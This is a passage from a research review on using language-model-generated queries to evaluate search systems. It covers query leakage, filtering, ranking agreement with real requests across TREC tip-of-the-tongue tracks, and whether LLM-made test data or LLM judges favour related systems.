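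In a separate check on two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item, in 96 questions to each model. But all five models rated real items with a good record higher than invented ones, by an average of 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. Lee and colleagues measured ratings rather than queries, and they did not test whether people would also prefer the sound of a real name. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the generator's self-reports to check for leaks.

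Narrower instructions seem to work better. The generator for *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), a search model trained on indirectly worded queries, was instructed to avoid names and rare words from the source document, and names leaked at a rate of only 1.7–6.4%. Ordinary vocabulary was harder to control. On one of the four tasks, the generated queries shared considerably more common words with their sources than the benchmark's official queries did.

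Another option is to choose subjects the model knows little about. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes simulated experts that were supposed to answer only from the documents they retrieved. The organisers told the model to do so, but considered it more robust to remove the questions it could already answer. A benchmark builder could use documents that are private or newer than the generator's training data. This does not help if the generator learns the answer from being shown the document.

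### Filtering after generation

The simplest filter checks whether the generated text contains the answer's name. He et al. applied this filter to generated tip-of-the-tongue requests and had the model try again up to three times if the name appeared. This catches the most obvious leak but misses any other detail that the user would not have known.

Ma and colleagues filtered by concept, collecting between 455 and 770 candidate queries per topic and keeping the one with the fewest flagged concepts. The chosen query had no flagged concepts in 99 of the 100 topics, and five candidates were enough to find such a query for 95% of topics. This filtering lowered nDCG@10 to 0.157, compared with 0.176 for a randomly chosen candidate. When they also required a reasonable share of words that were common among the workers, the score rose to 0.174.

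Prompts that listed the specific terms to avoid also worked well. On 40 topics where flagged concepts had appeared, 94.9% of the new queries contained none.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the same rule both chose the queries and measured success. The rule misses some leaks and removes some words that aren't leaks. The method also needs relevance judgements and dozens of human queries for each topic, and a builder who has those has much less use for synthetic queries. It makes more sense to use the method on a collection like UQV100, to find out which kinds of topic leak most before building a benchmark elsewhere.

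A language model can't easily replace the human evidence. Six models repeated the annotators' task. Of the concepts that people had said would require research, the models classed 16–32% as common knowledge. The models' labels matched one another much more closely than they matched people's. A filter built on those labels would let through many of the terms it was meant to catch.

### Writing queries without seeing the page

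In blind writing, whoever writes the query doesn't see the document. Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025) gave their generators only limited information, such as summaries and metadata, for *ViDoRe Benchmark V2*, a benchmark for searching page images. They then discarded the many irrelevant queries this produced and had people review the rest.

The method is only partly blind, because the summary comes from the document. A summary of the brake repair page might well mention removing road film, and the generator could then put that in a query. Discarding irrelevant queries also removes questions that the collection cannot answer, which real users also ask. Macé and colleagues did not compare their queries with ones written with the page visible, so their results don't show how much hiding the page helped.

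The next version of the benchmark allows a better test. Loison and colleagues collected queries from a model that saw summaries, people who saw summaries, and people who saw the pages themselves. They then ran all the queries through the best search model they had tested.

| Who wrote the query, and from what | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Model, from a summary | 0.521 |
| Person, from a summary | 0.565 |
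| Person, from the page | 0.726 |

Seeing the page made a difference of 0.16, almost four times the difference between people and the model when both had summaries. It made the queries easier for all seven types of question, including yes-or-no questions and comparisons. Having people write the queries evidently doesn't prevent this problem, which would also affect a benchmark whose builders pay experts to write questions about documents in front of them.

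Part of the gap may instead arise because some summaries covered two or three sections of a document. Queries based on them may have needed several pages to answer, which tends to lower scores. There was also no group in which a model saw the page. None of the three groups consists of real users' queries, so a lower score is not in itself more realistic.

The ViDoRe V3 prompt also included an instruction to rephrase the source instead of copying its wording. This could remove too much shared wording, since people who know a field often use the same terms as its documents. Hiding the documents from the model also doesn't remove what it learned in training. Ma and colleagues gave their models no documents under the three backstory prompts, but the models still used terms from the answer.

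### False memories

Tip-of-the-tongue requests need a different limit on what the generator may know, because the user has already seen the thing they are looking for. The generator may know the plot of a forgotten film, but not as completely and accurately as an encyclopedia would describe it.

Withholding the information altogether doesn't work well. He et al. tested pairs of prompts with and without a summary of the film's Wikipedia page. Removing the summary lowered the tau with forum requests from 0.49 to 0.26 in one pair and from 0.46 to 0.15 in another. But a generator that has the summary tends to present facts as memories. The sample that Arguello et al. print about cirrostratus clouds mentions a grandfather but otherwise reads like a reference entry. The narrator recalls that the clouds were high and thread-like, thickened over time, warned of storms and brought no rain.

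Real tip-of-the-tongue requests also contain false memories, which *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) describes as frequent. *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier count by Hagen and colleagues, who found incorrect information in 240 of 2,755 questions posted to Yahoo! Answers, or about 9%. Most of those questions were about websites, so the rate for films could be quite different.

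Generators can add errors when the prompt suggests it, as the TREC 2025 prompt does, but people make errors because their memories fade and get mixed up with memories of similar experiences. Someone who saw two submarine films in the same summer may remember a scene from one as part of the other. Since the scene matches a real film, a search system may return that other film instead of the right one. If a generator changes the captain's dog into a cat, the error may not match any other film, and a system can rely on the correct details.

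The two kinds of error therefore test different abilities, even if they are equally common. Azzopardi and de Rijke's 2006 query generator had the same limitation, because its errors had no such cause either.

Forgetting is also uneven. The 2021 paper describes an experiment in which people watched a 30-minute film and answered questions about it between three hours and nine months later. Their memory of themes and social scenes faded faster than their memory of other aspects. Nothing would make a generator working from a plot summary leave these out first.

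Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 2026) ran classic memory experiments on people and models, and found that the models remembered more even when told to imitate people. Better prompts and a component they call a compactor made the models' forgetting more human-like, and preliminary results suggest this may help in simulating students. For film requests, a benchmark builder could try giving the generator summaries of two similar films and having it describe one with a detail from the other. This would imitate one cause of real errors, but the builder would still need real requests to know how often to include them.

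## Whether synthetic and real queries rank systems alike

Generated requests that are too tidy, too uniform and too well informed can still rank search systems correctly if these faults help or hurt every system about equally. The best evidence that this can happen comes from tip-of-the-tongue requests. Researchers compared how synthetic requests and forum posts about the same films ranked search systems, then repeated the comparison on systems built by other teams.

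### Forty systems and one set of films

He and colleagues chose films that people had already asked about on I Remember This Movie, so each had a real request. They told GPT-4o to summarize each film's Wikipedia page in two paragraphs, focusing on the plot and ignoring the names of the director and actors. In a second prompt, they gave GPT-4o the title and summary and told it to play someone who had watched the film long ago, had forgotten its name and was posting about it on a site like Reddit. Most versions of this prompt also included rules like those in the TREC 2025 prompt, and the program applied the name check described earlier.

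The researchers ran the forum requests and the synthetic ones through the same 40 systems. These included BM25 and another keyword method with various settings, dense models of several sizes, GPT-3.5 and the top system from TREC's 2023 tip-of-the-tongue track. To widen the range of quality, they also damaged some dense models by resetting the weights in certain layers. They scored each system by how high it ranked the right film, then compared the system rankings from the two sets of requests.

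Both sets of requests are for the same films, which makes the comparison a better test of wording. A film with a short, uninformative Wikipedia page is hard to find whether a person or a model writes the request, so most of the disagreement between the rankings should come from how the requests are written.

The table shows 10 of the 13 configurations tried. The last column gives the Earth Mover's Distance between the mix of sentence types in the synthetic requests and the mix in the forum posts. A lower distance means the two mixes are more alike.

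| Prompt | Page summary | Temperature | Tau (reciprocal rank) | Tau (nDCG) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant, 9 rules | No | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.090 |
| Writing assistant, 9 rules | Yes | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.101 |
| Role play, 6 examples | No | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.058 |
| Role play, 6 examples | No | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.053 |
| Role play, 6 examples | Yes | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.028 |
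| Role play, 13 rules | Yes | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Role play, 14 rules | Yes | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| Role play, 14 rules | Yes | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.062 |
| Role play, 14 rules | Yes | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.059 |
| Role play, 7 required and 7 optional rules | Yes | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.026 |

Forty systems make 780 pairs. With the final prompt, synthetic and real queries ranked roughly 95 of those pairs in opposite orders. With the worst prompts, the number was more than 330, which is not much better than the 390 expected by chance.

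The page summary made a large difference. Without one, GPT-4o has to rely on what it learned about the film in training. It may then produce details too vague or too wrong for any system to use, which would make the ranking of the systems mostly noise.

There is much less evidence on temperature. He et al. conclude that lower temperatures worked better, perhaps because the model followed the rules more closely. But the best result with 14 rules came at 0.5, the highest temperature they tried with that many rules. With 13 rules, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered tau on reciprocal rank from 0.69 to 0.65 and left tau on nDCG at 0.68.

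### Resemblance without agreement

Prompts that came closer to forum language did not always have a higher tau. The prompt with six example requests and a page summary came almost as close to forum language as the final prompt, but its tau was only about 0.45. The 14-rule prompt at a temperature of 0.5 was twice as far from forum language and reached 0.70. Six examples without a summary and 14 rules with a summary were almost equally far from the forum posts (0.053 and 0.054), yet their taus were 0.14 and 0.67.

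The distance measure counts types of sentence but ignores how useful each sentence is for finding the film. "There was a man who went somewhere" and "a soldier at a ruined fort makes friends with a wolf" both count as sentences about the film, but the second is much more useful to a search system. A generator can therefore reproduce the forum's mix of plot, doubt and opinion while giving systems far more or far less help than real forum posts do.

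The final prompt did best on both counts, so a benchmark builder doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. But someone who chose a generator by its language alone could easily have picked the six-example prompt.

### People as substitutes for forum posters

He et al. ran the same kind of test on requests they had elicited from people. System rankings from the elicited film requests agreed with those from forum requests at a tau of 0.61 on reciprocal rank and 0.64 on nDCG. GPT-4o's best requests scored higher, at 0.76 and 0.72, which seems to suggest that a language model imitates forum posters better than people do.

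That conclusion would be premature, because the comparison used different films and a different forum. The researchers looked for forum requests about the films their participants had described by searching the Reddit collection TOMT-KIS for replies containing those titles. A short title such as *Up* could match a reply about something else. The search produced 303 forum requests to compare with 178 confirmed elicited ones, so the two sets did not correspond one to one.

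GPT-4o also had the advantage of help that the seven participants did not get. The researchers kept revising its instructions and checking whether the resulting rankings matched the forum's.

There is no comparison between two sets of forum requests for the same films. Chen and Sakai's random halves of real query sets, described earlier, produced rankings of systems that agreed at average taus of 0.64 and 0.76. Those figures come from different systems and a different kind of search, but they suggest that 0.76 could be close to the best any substitute could achieve.

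### Tuning the prompt on the test

The researchers measured the tau of 0.76 on the same films, forum requests and systems that they used to choose the prompt. *Synthetic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, an early poster on the project by He, Kim and Diaz, describes 12 rounds of refinement, with progress measured by tau. The best result from many attempts tends to look better than it is because it is partly due to chance.

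Chance could account for much of the final prompt's lead over similar prompts, including the apparent benefit of dividing the rules into required and optional ones. In the published figures, the seven configurations that combined role play, rules and a summary had an average tau of 0.68 on reciprocal rank, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If all seven were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score roughly 0.68 + 1.35 × 0.04 ≈ 0.73. Chance variation of this size is far too small to explain the increase from at most 0.46 with examples to at least 0.65 with rules.

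He and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on real Reddit requests about celebrities and landmarks. It then reached taus of 0.81 and 0.84 on films. The training requests were about other subjects, so the model could not simply have memorised the film requests. The result is promising, but the method requires real requests, and the researchers still tested it on the films they had used throughout.

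Requests about landmarks and people should provide a more independent test. The researchers manually collected real requests from Reddit, 22 about landmarks and 70 about people, and generated synthetic requests for the same subjects.

| Subject | Real requests | Tau (reciprocal rank) | Tau (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 22 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| People | 70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The results are weaker than for films, as one would expect if the film figure were somewhat inflated. But with only 22 requests, noise in the real ranking alone could lower tau. It is also unclear how independent the test was. He and colleagues describe adapting the film prompt with small changes of wording, but *Overview of the TREC 2024 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*, by Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, describes revising the prompt for each subject to maximise tau, using Reddit requests for celebrities and landmarks.

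The choice of systems also affects the result. Damaged models are easy to rank near the bottom, which raises tau. The many versions of BM25 probably lower it, because systems that differ only in a setting or two can swap places by chance. He and colleagues don't report tau without the damaged models, so the net effect is unknown.

### New systems and new requests

TREC's tip-of-the-tongue track tested the method on systems that had not been used to design the prompts. In 2024 it used 150 new forum requests about films and 450 synthetic requests, divided equally between films, celebrities and landmarks. Six groups, including the organisers, submitted 18 runs, each containing one system's results for the whole set.

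| Requests compared, TREC 2024 | Tau |
|---|---|
| Forum films and synthetic films | 0.79 |
| Forum films and synthetic celebrities | 0.81 |
| Forum films and synthetic landmarks | 0.74 |
| Synthetic films and synthetic celebrities | 0.91 |
| Synthetic films and synthetic landmarks | 0.82 |
| Synthetic celebrities and synthetic landmarks | 0.80 |

The agreement did not fall sharply for new systems, which is reassuring after so much tuning. The table also shows no visible benefit from matching the subject. Synthetic requests about celebrities ranked the runs as much like forum requests about films as synthetic requests about films did. About 7 of the 153 pairs of runs changed order between synthetic film requests and synthetic celebrity requests, compared with about 16 between forum film requests and synthetic film requests. The numbers are small, but they suggest that synthetic requests have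 something in common that forum requests lack.

The 2025 track was larger and more varied, with 622 requests and 32 runs. Arguello and colleagues took 172 requests from the film forum and 150 from NIST assessors, who described films, celebrities and landmarks after seeing pictures. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o each generated another 150, three for each of 50 kinds of subject.

| Requests compared, TREC 2025 | Tau | Pairs of runs in a different order (of 496) |
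|---|---|---|
| Forum and synthetic | 0.847 | about 38 |
| Forum and assessor | 0.703 | about 74 |
| Assessor and synthetic | 0.737 | about 65 |

The strongest case for substitution is that the synthetic requests came closer than the assessors' requests to ranking the systems as the forum requests did, even though real people wrote the assessors' requests. On these figures, anyone who would accept requests elicited from people in place of forum posts has no obvious reason to reject synthetic ones.

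The result is more surprising given the subjects of the requests. All the forum requests were about films, as were a third of the assessors' requests. The synthetic set probably contained no films, because the whole test set covered 53 kinds of subject, which equals the 50 synthetic kinds plus the assessors' three. Yet the synthetic set's ranking of systems still agreed better with the ranking from the forum requests.

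The gap has other possible explanations that are less favorable to the synthetic requests. The synthetic set had twice as many requests as the assessors' set, so its ranking contained less sampling noise and could agree better with any other ranking. The assessors' requests were also easier. The typical system scored close to the maximum on many of them, and requests that nearly every system answers perfectly do little to separate the systems. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) report that their best run had an nDCG of 0.65 on the assessors' requests, against 0.32 on forum requests and 0.37 on synthetic ones.

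A fairer comparison would use the same subjects for both kinds of request. The 584 elicited requests all have synthetic counterparts already, because He and colleagues generated a synthetic request for every film, person and landmark in the picture collection they showed to participants. Forum requests for the same subjects are harder to find, especially for landmarks.

### How much the spread of runs contributes

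The 32 runs in 2025 included near-duplicates and varied widely in quality. The leading team submitted four versions of its system, with nDCG scores between 0.65 and 0.68, and the next best run scored 0.41. The two lowest runs scored 0.0008 and zero. One team's run penalised negated terms, but the penalty changed nothing, so its scores were identical to those of the organisers' BM25 baseline.

Almost any set of requests would rank the top four runs first and the two failures last. If all three sets did so, nearly every disagreement must be among the 26 runs in between, which make 325 pairs. Tau among those 26 would then be about 0.77 for forum and synthetic requests, 0.55 for forum and assessor requests, and 0.60 for assessor and synthetic requests. The synthetic requests would still agree with the forum requests more closely than the assessor requests do, but they would order about one in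 nine of these pairs differently from the forum requests.

The source of the queries matters more to someone developing a system than to someone choosing a winner. The leading team won by so much that the source hardly mattered, but most development work consists of smaller decisions, such as whether to start with keyword search or a dense model. Zhou and colleagues compared these two options on TREC's development sets, recording how often the right page appeared in the top 1,000 results.

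| Development set | BM25 | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Forum requests about films, first set | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Forum requests about films, second set | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| The 2024 test requests, mostly synthetic | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The dense model was slightly better on forum requests, but BM25 was well ahead on the mostly synthetic set. A likely reason is that the generator wrote from Wikipedia text and repeated some of its words. The mostly synthetic set also included celebrities and landmarks, though, so the change of subject may be partly responsible. The same dense model again found the right page more often than BM25 (0.55 to 0.49) on the 2025 test set, which was nearly half synthetic. A reversal between two systems can easily go unnoticed in an overall tau, because they are only one pair among hundreds.

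In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues report taus above 0.77 between requests they generated and the originals. They calculated these taus from the vectors that represent the texts, so the taus measure similarity of meaning, though readers could mistake them for agreement between system rankings. They also took the originals from the mostly synthetic set, so the comparison is largely between two batches of generated text.

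In an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), Bruno Sotic and Jaap Kamps report a similar problem with a single change. They removed hedges, the phrases with which people express doubt, before running each search. nDCG rose by 25.4% on the mostly synthetic development set but by only 2.7% on the official 2025 test set, a gain that was not statistically significant. They warn that developers who tune systems on simulated requests may fit them to patterns specific to the generator. Hedges are an obvious example of such a pattern, because the prompts required expressions of doubt.

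Of the 622 test requests, 300 were also synthetic, although Sotic and Kamps present the result as a difference between simulated and human requests. The two sets also differed in their generators, prompt and subjects. Separate results for the forum, assessor and synthetic requests would show which of these changes removed the benefit. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the older set would have expected a large improvement and seen almost none.

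### Chinese, Japanese and Korean

In 2026 a team with some of the same members extended the method to Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* compares synthetic and real requests using 27 search systems for each language. These include keyword methods, a GPT-4o-based system and dense models, five of them chosen for that language.

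The researchers varied the language of the prompt and the language of the Wikipedia page given to GPT-4o. They could try all four combinations for subjects that also had an English page, but could vary only the prompt for the rest. They then averaged tau over three measures and kept the best combination in each case.

| Language | Subjects without an English page: best combination | Mean tau | Subjects with an English page: best combination | Mean tau |
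|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese prompt, Chinese page | 0.68 | Chinese prompt, English page | 0.75 |
| Japanese | English prompt, Japanese page | 0.52 | English prompt, Japanese page | 0.54 |
| Korean | English prompt, Korean page | 0.62 | Korean prompt, Korean page | 0.73 |

The method works less well in Japanese, where even the best combination of prompt and pages ordered almost a quarter of the pairs of systems differently from real queries. With a Japanese prompt and Japanese pages on all kinds of subjects, Pearson's r was 0.95 but tau was only 0.45. The researchers rely on tau because a few outlying systems can inflate r.

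They used a language model to translate some of their "real" requests from English, because they wanted 150 subjects per language and could not find enough forum posts in some languages. A translated request contains what an English speaker chose to mention, in the model's wording, so it may be poor evidence of how a Korean speaker would describe a half-remembered television drama. The description of the method doesn't give the number of translated requests for each language, which makes it hard to know how far to trust each tau.

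Translation may also have influenced the choice of method. For Chinese, synthetic requests based on English pages gave a higher average tau than those based on Chinese pages (about 0.74 versus 0.64). The researchers infer that English articles contain more detail. But if many of the Chinese reference requests were translated from English posts, synthetic requests based on English pages would have an advantage for that reason alone. Recalculating tau using only posts originally written in Chinese would help separate the two explanations.

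The evidence for using local pages in Korean and Japanese is weak. For subjects with both Korean and English pages, the averages were 0.71 for Korean and 0.72 for English, although the researchers describe a clear win for Korean. Korean pages did better on nDCG and worse on reciprocal rank. The corresponding averages in Japanese were 0.49 and 0.48. Only the Chinese results show a sizeable effect of the page's language, and the doubt about translation applies to them.

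The researchers chose each combination using the same comparison that produced the reported tau, as they had with the English film prompt. They then generated 5,000 requests per language. NTCIR, an evaluation forum based in Japan, adopted the collections for a shared task in 2026, and teams had until 30 July to submit results on 500 test requests in each language they entered. Running the same systems on a few hundred untranslated forum posts would provide an independent check, which the original study lacks.

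### Search settings and answer-writing models

How well synthetic and real queries agree on rankings also depends on which part of a system varies. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studies systems that retrieve passages and then use a language model to write an answer from them. One experiment varied only the retrieval settings, and another varied only the model that wrote the answers.

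The study used four sets of questions with human reference answers. Two came from the public datasets SQuAD, whose questions crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and ASQA, whose questions are deliberately ambiguous. The other two contained real questions people had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pega, 94 about a product called Launchpad and 99 about sales. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions and answers from documents in the same collection. The researchers did not filter the output because they wanted to test the simplest version of the method.

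The retrieval experiment compared four settings. In three of them, the system could pass on up to one, five or ten passages that were similar enough to the question. In the fourth, it could pass on ten passages regardless of how similar they were. Synthetic and human questions generally ranked these settings alike. The average tau across the datasets was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference answer. It was 0.67 both with ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, and with a measure of similarity in meaning.

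Four settings make only six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that one pair was in the wrong order. The test was also fairly easy. On most datasets and measures, providing more passages produced better answers, and any reasonable set of questions would probably show that. It is much less clear that synthetic questions could be used to identify the better of two good retrieval methods that each return ten passages.

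The rankings from synthetic and human questions barely agreed on one measure, context precision, where the average tau was 0.08. This measure uses a language model to judge whether the useful passages appear near the top of the results. Every setting scored well on synthetic questions, because GPT-4o had written each question from a single document and the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer it. The one-passage setting did noticeably worse on most of the human sets. A developer who checked this measure only on synthetic questions might decide to save money by retrieving one passage, and real users would get worse answers.

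Rankings from synthetic and real queries agreed much less for answer-writing models. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, all now several generations old, while keeping retrieval fixed. Agreement was moderate or strong for some combinations of dataset and measure, but tau was near zero or negative for others, with no general pattern.

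Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the models' scores depend on the kind of question and answer expected because the models differ in style. Style could hardly affect the comparison of the four retrieval settings, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in all of them. Human reference answers averaged 4 words in SQuAD, 70 in Launchpad and 204 in Sales, whereas the synthetic answers did not vary in this way. A model that writes long answers could therefore do well on the human Sales questions and badly on the synthetic ones, even if its answers were equally correct.

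The reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them, such as whether the retrieved passages support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. The synthetic questions were also generally more specific and technical than the human ones, except in SQuAD, where the human questions were already very specific.

In the human benchmark, people wrote the reference answers for Launchpad and Sales by editing the chatbots' replies. Measures of shared wording could therefore favour whichever model wrote most like the one behind the chatbot. This bias, rather than the synthetic questions, may explain some of the disagreement about models.

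The researchers compared four or five systems at a time and did not test for statistical significance. Their results still justify using synthetic questions for a first pass at choosing retrieval settings, as long as the developer looks at more than one measure. Even the hundred or so real questions that Pega had collected for each chatbot would be a safer guide for choosing the model that generates the answers, if someone writes the reference answers from scratch.

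## Whether synthetic text favours systems built on related models

Model affinity is an advantage for systems built on the model that made the test data, or on a related one. Suppose a company uses test queries written by GPT-4 to compare a search system built on GPT-4 with one built on another model. If the GPT-4 system wins, it may be better, or the queries may happen to suit it.

A higher score on synthetic data doesn't show affinity, because the data may be easier for every system. The question is whether related systems gain more than unrelated ones:

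affinity = gain of related systems − gain of unrelated systems

Here a system's gain is its score on model-made data minus its score on human-made data. If the GPT-4 system scores 0.50 on human-made data and 0.62 on model-made data, and its rival scores 0.50 and 0.57, the affinity is the difference between their gains, 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

A language model can write a benchmark's queries or judge which documents are relevant, and either role could give an advantage to search systems built on a related model. Removing that advantage requires new queries if it comes from the writing and new relevance labels if it comes from the judging. If GPT-4 does both jobs, an experiment can't show which one causes the advantage.

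### How an advantage could arise

Some rerankers score a document by the probability a language model assigns to the query given that document. If the same model generated the query from the document, the query consists of words the model rates as probable given that document, so the document gets a high score. A person's query for the same document would usually contain words the model rates as less probable.

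Research in a neighbouring field offers some evidence for this mechanism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels of models that judge other models' answers, and every model family tested gave extra support to its own family's answers. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or piece of a word in their own family's answers as in other answers. Accounting for that difference reduced the extra support by 61%.

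Systems with different names can also share training data. At TREC 2023, 30 of the 35 submitted passage rankings came from systems trained partly on MS MARCO. One of the two query generators was also trained partly on it. Any advantage from this shared data would go to nearly every system, so comparing the generator's model family with the rest could fail to show it.

Developers also train search models on synthetic queries. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) reports that this raised a model's score on one mathematical search task from 16.9 to 32.9, compared with 25.5 after training on an existing set of queries. If the same generator writes both the training queries and the test queries, some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to the generator, and that part would disappear on real queries.

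Training can change which texts a retriever prefers. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the dense retriever Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on them, and favoured model-written ones after training on a model-written version of the same collection. But *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) links a preference for model-written text to training on MS MARCO, whose passages are older than modern writing assistants. A retriever can therefore prefer model-written text without having been trained on any. Both studies concern documents, and neither shows that the same happens with queries.

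### The TREC 2023 experiment

The main retrieval evidence on whether synthetic text favours systems built on related models comes from the 2023 Deep Learning track. Craswell and colleagues describe it in the track's overview, and *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) analyses it further.

GPT-4 wrote one query for each sampled passage, and a much smaller model, a version of T5 trained on MS MARCO, wrote 100. The organisers then picked T5 queries that matched a sample from the previous year in length and in the number of words shared with a relevant passage. They did not do this for GPT-4, so the length of its queries reflects how GPT-4 writes, whereas the T5 queries are as short as real ones because the organisers selected them to be.

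| | Real | T5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries offered to assessors | 147 | 48 | 49 |
| Queries kept | 51 | 13 | 18 |
| Average length in words (range) | 5.8 (2–14) | 5.7 (4–8) | 10.7 (6–15) |
| Passages per query graded above 0 | 120 | 72 | 78 |

NIST's assessors labelled results for all 82 queries. Rahmani and colleagues ranked the 31 runs that searched the whole collection, once on the real queries and once on the synthetic ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.815, so about 43 of the 465 pairs of runs changed order. The overview gives 0.85, probably because it includes four more runs, mostly weak ones, that only reranked passages the organisers supplied.

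The agreement depended on having full labels. Tau was 0.86 when Rahmani and colleagues used GPT-4's labels for the synthetic queries, but fell to 0.16 when they counted only the passage each query was generated from as relevant.

To test whether synthetic queries favour systems built on related models, the researchers grouped the runs by whether they used GPT models, T5 models, both or neither. They plotted each run's score on real queries against its score on synthetic ones and checked whether any group stood out. Using human labels, Craswell and colleagues found that GPT-4 queries slightly overestimated GPT-based systems and that T5 queries showed almost no bias towards T5-based ones, and concluded that there was no clear evidence of favouritism. Rahmani and colleagues reported "little to no bias", but their plots used GPT-4's labels for the synthetic queries, so the two scores differed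 in who labelled the results as well as in where the queries came from.

### A regression on the same data

In 2025, however, a team including several of the same researchers reported a systematic bias in favour of systems that match the model used to build the test collection (*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*).

Part of the evidence is a mixed-effects regression. It starts from a baseline score and estimates how much to add or subtract for each feature of an observation, such as the judge or the query's length. Each observation is one run's score on one query under one judge, so 35 runs, 82 queries and 2 judges give 5,740 observations. The regression gives each run its own starting level because some runs are generally better than others. It also includes interactions, which are extra amounts that apply only when two features occur together.

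| Feature | Effect on nDCG | Effect on average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judged the results | +0.207* | +0.069* |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059* | +0.030* |
| Extra when GPT-4 judged a GPT-based system | +0.018 | +0.032* |
| Extra when GPT-4 judged a system using both GPT and T5 | +0.003 | −0.027* |
| Extra when GPT-4 judged results for a GPT-4 query | −0.040* | +0.026* |

*Statistically significant at p < 0.05.

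The largest number in the table, 0.207, applies to keyword systems as well as GPT-based ones, so it mostly reflects GPT-4's leniency as a judge rather than any favouring of related systems. As the published equation is written, it is the effect when query length and the other numerical features are zero, which is not quite an average. The 0.059 for GPT-4 queries also applies to every kind of system.

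Any favouring of related models would appear in the interactions, which are small and inconsistent. GPT-4's labels gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on average precision, but systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027. The extra 0.018 for GPT-based systems on nDCG could be chance. When GPT-4 also judged the results for its own queries, the nDCG bonus for those queries fell from 0.059 to 0.019, whereas self-favouring would have raised it.

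### What the regression leaves out

The regression has no term for GPT-4 queries combined with GPT-based systems, so it can't show whether the queries favour those systems. The paper claims that they do, based on scatter plots of results for 18 queries, but Craswell and colleagues drew no clear conclusion from results for the same queries.

The regression also gives each run, but not each query, its own starting level. It therefore treats 35 runs answering the same 18 queries, under two judges, as 1,260 independent observations about GPT-4 queries. If queries still differed with a standard deviation of 0.15 after adjusting for length and difficulty, the difference between the 18 GPT-4 queries and the other 64 would have a standard error of 0.15 × √(1/18 + 1/64) ≈ 0.04, three times the published 0.013. With a standard error that large, even the 0.059 could be due to chance.

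The missing term would be worth adding, since the data are public, but 18 queries would be too few to detect a small affinity. If the gap between GPT-based and other systems varied by the same amount from query to query, an affinity below about 0.08 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The runs also differed in ways other than their language model. Going by their names, at least two of the GPT-based runs only reordered the 100 passages supplied by the organisers, and they scored below 0.40 on nDCG. The best run, which used GPT-4 after other neural stages, scored 0.70. If GPT-4's long queries improved the search that produced those 100 passages, the runs that reordered them would gain whether or not they used GPT themselves.

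The evidence for an effect of using GPT-4 as a judge is much stronger. Every run is scored on all 82 queries under both judges, so differences in query difficulty cancel out. Judges from another model family are lenient too.

### Do model judges favour model-based rankers?

Krisztian Balog, Donald Metzler and Zhen Qin of Google DeepMind tested this in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They used the real queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, so synthetic queries could not affect the result. Several language models reranked BM25's top 100 passages, and Gemini models judged the rankings.

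For comparison, the researchers built "oracle" rankings from the human labels. One had the same 100 passages in the best possible order, and the others were made worse by swapping good results with bad ones. The table shows nDCG@10 for 2019.

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
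| Gemini 1.5 Flash reranker | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle with one swap | 0.824 | 0.827 | +0.003 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, all seven rerankers based on language models scored higher than the perfect oracle in both years. The researchers call this a clear and substantial bias towards such rankers.

However, BM25 gained about as much from the change of judge as the model-based rerankers did, so this comparison doesn't show that bias. BM25 did start lower, though, and had more room to rise.

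The oracle was bound to lose some of its advantage because it is the best possible order according to one set of human labels. A second person with slightly different opinions would probably also score it lower. Such disagreement may not explain a complete reversal, but the study needed a second set of human labels to show how much of the fall it accounts for.

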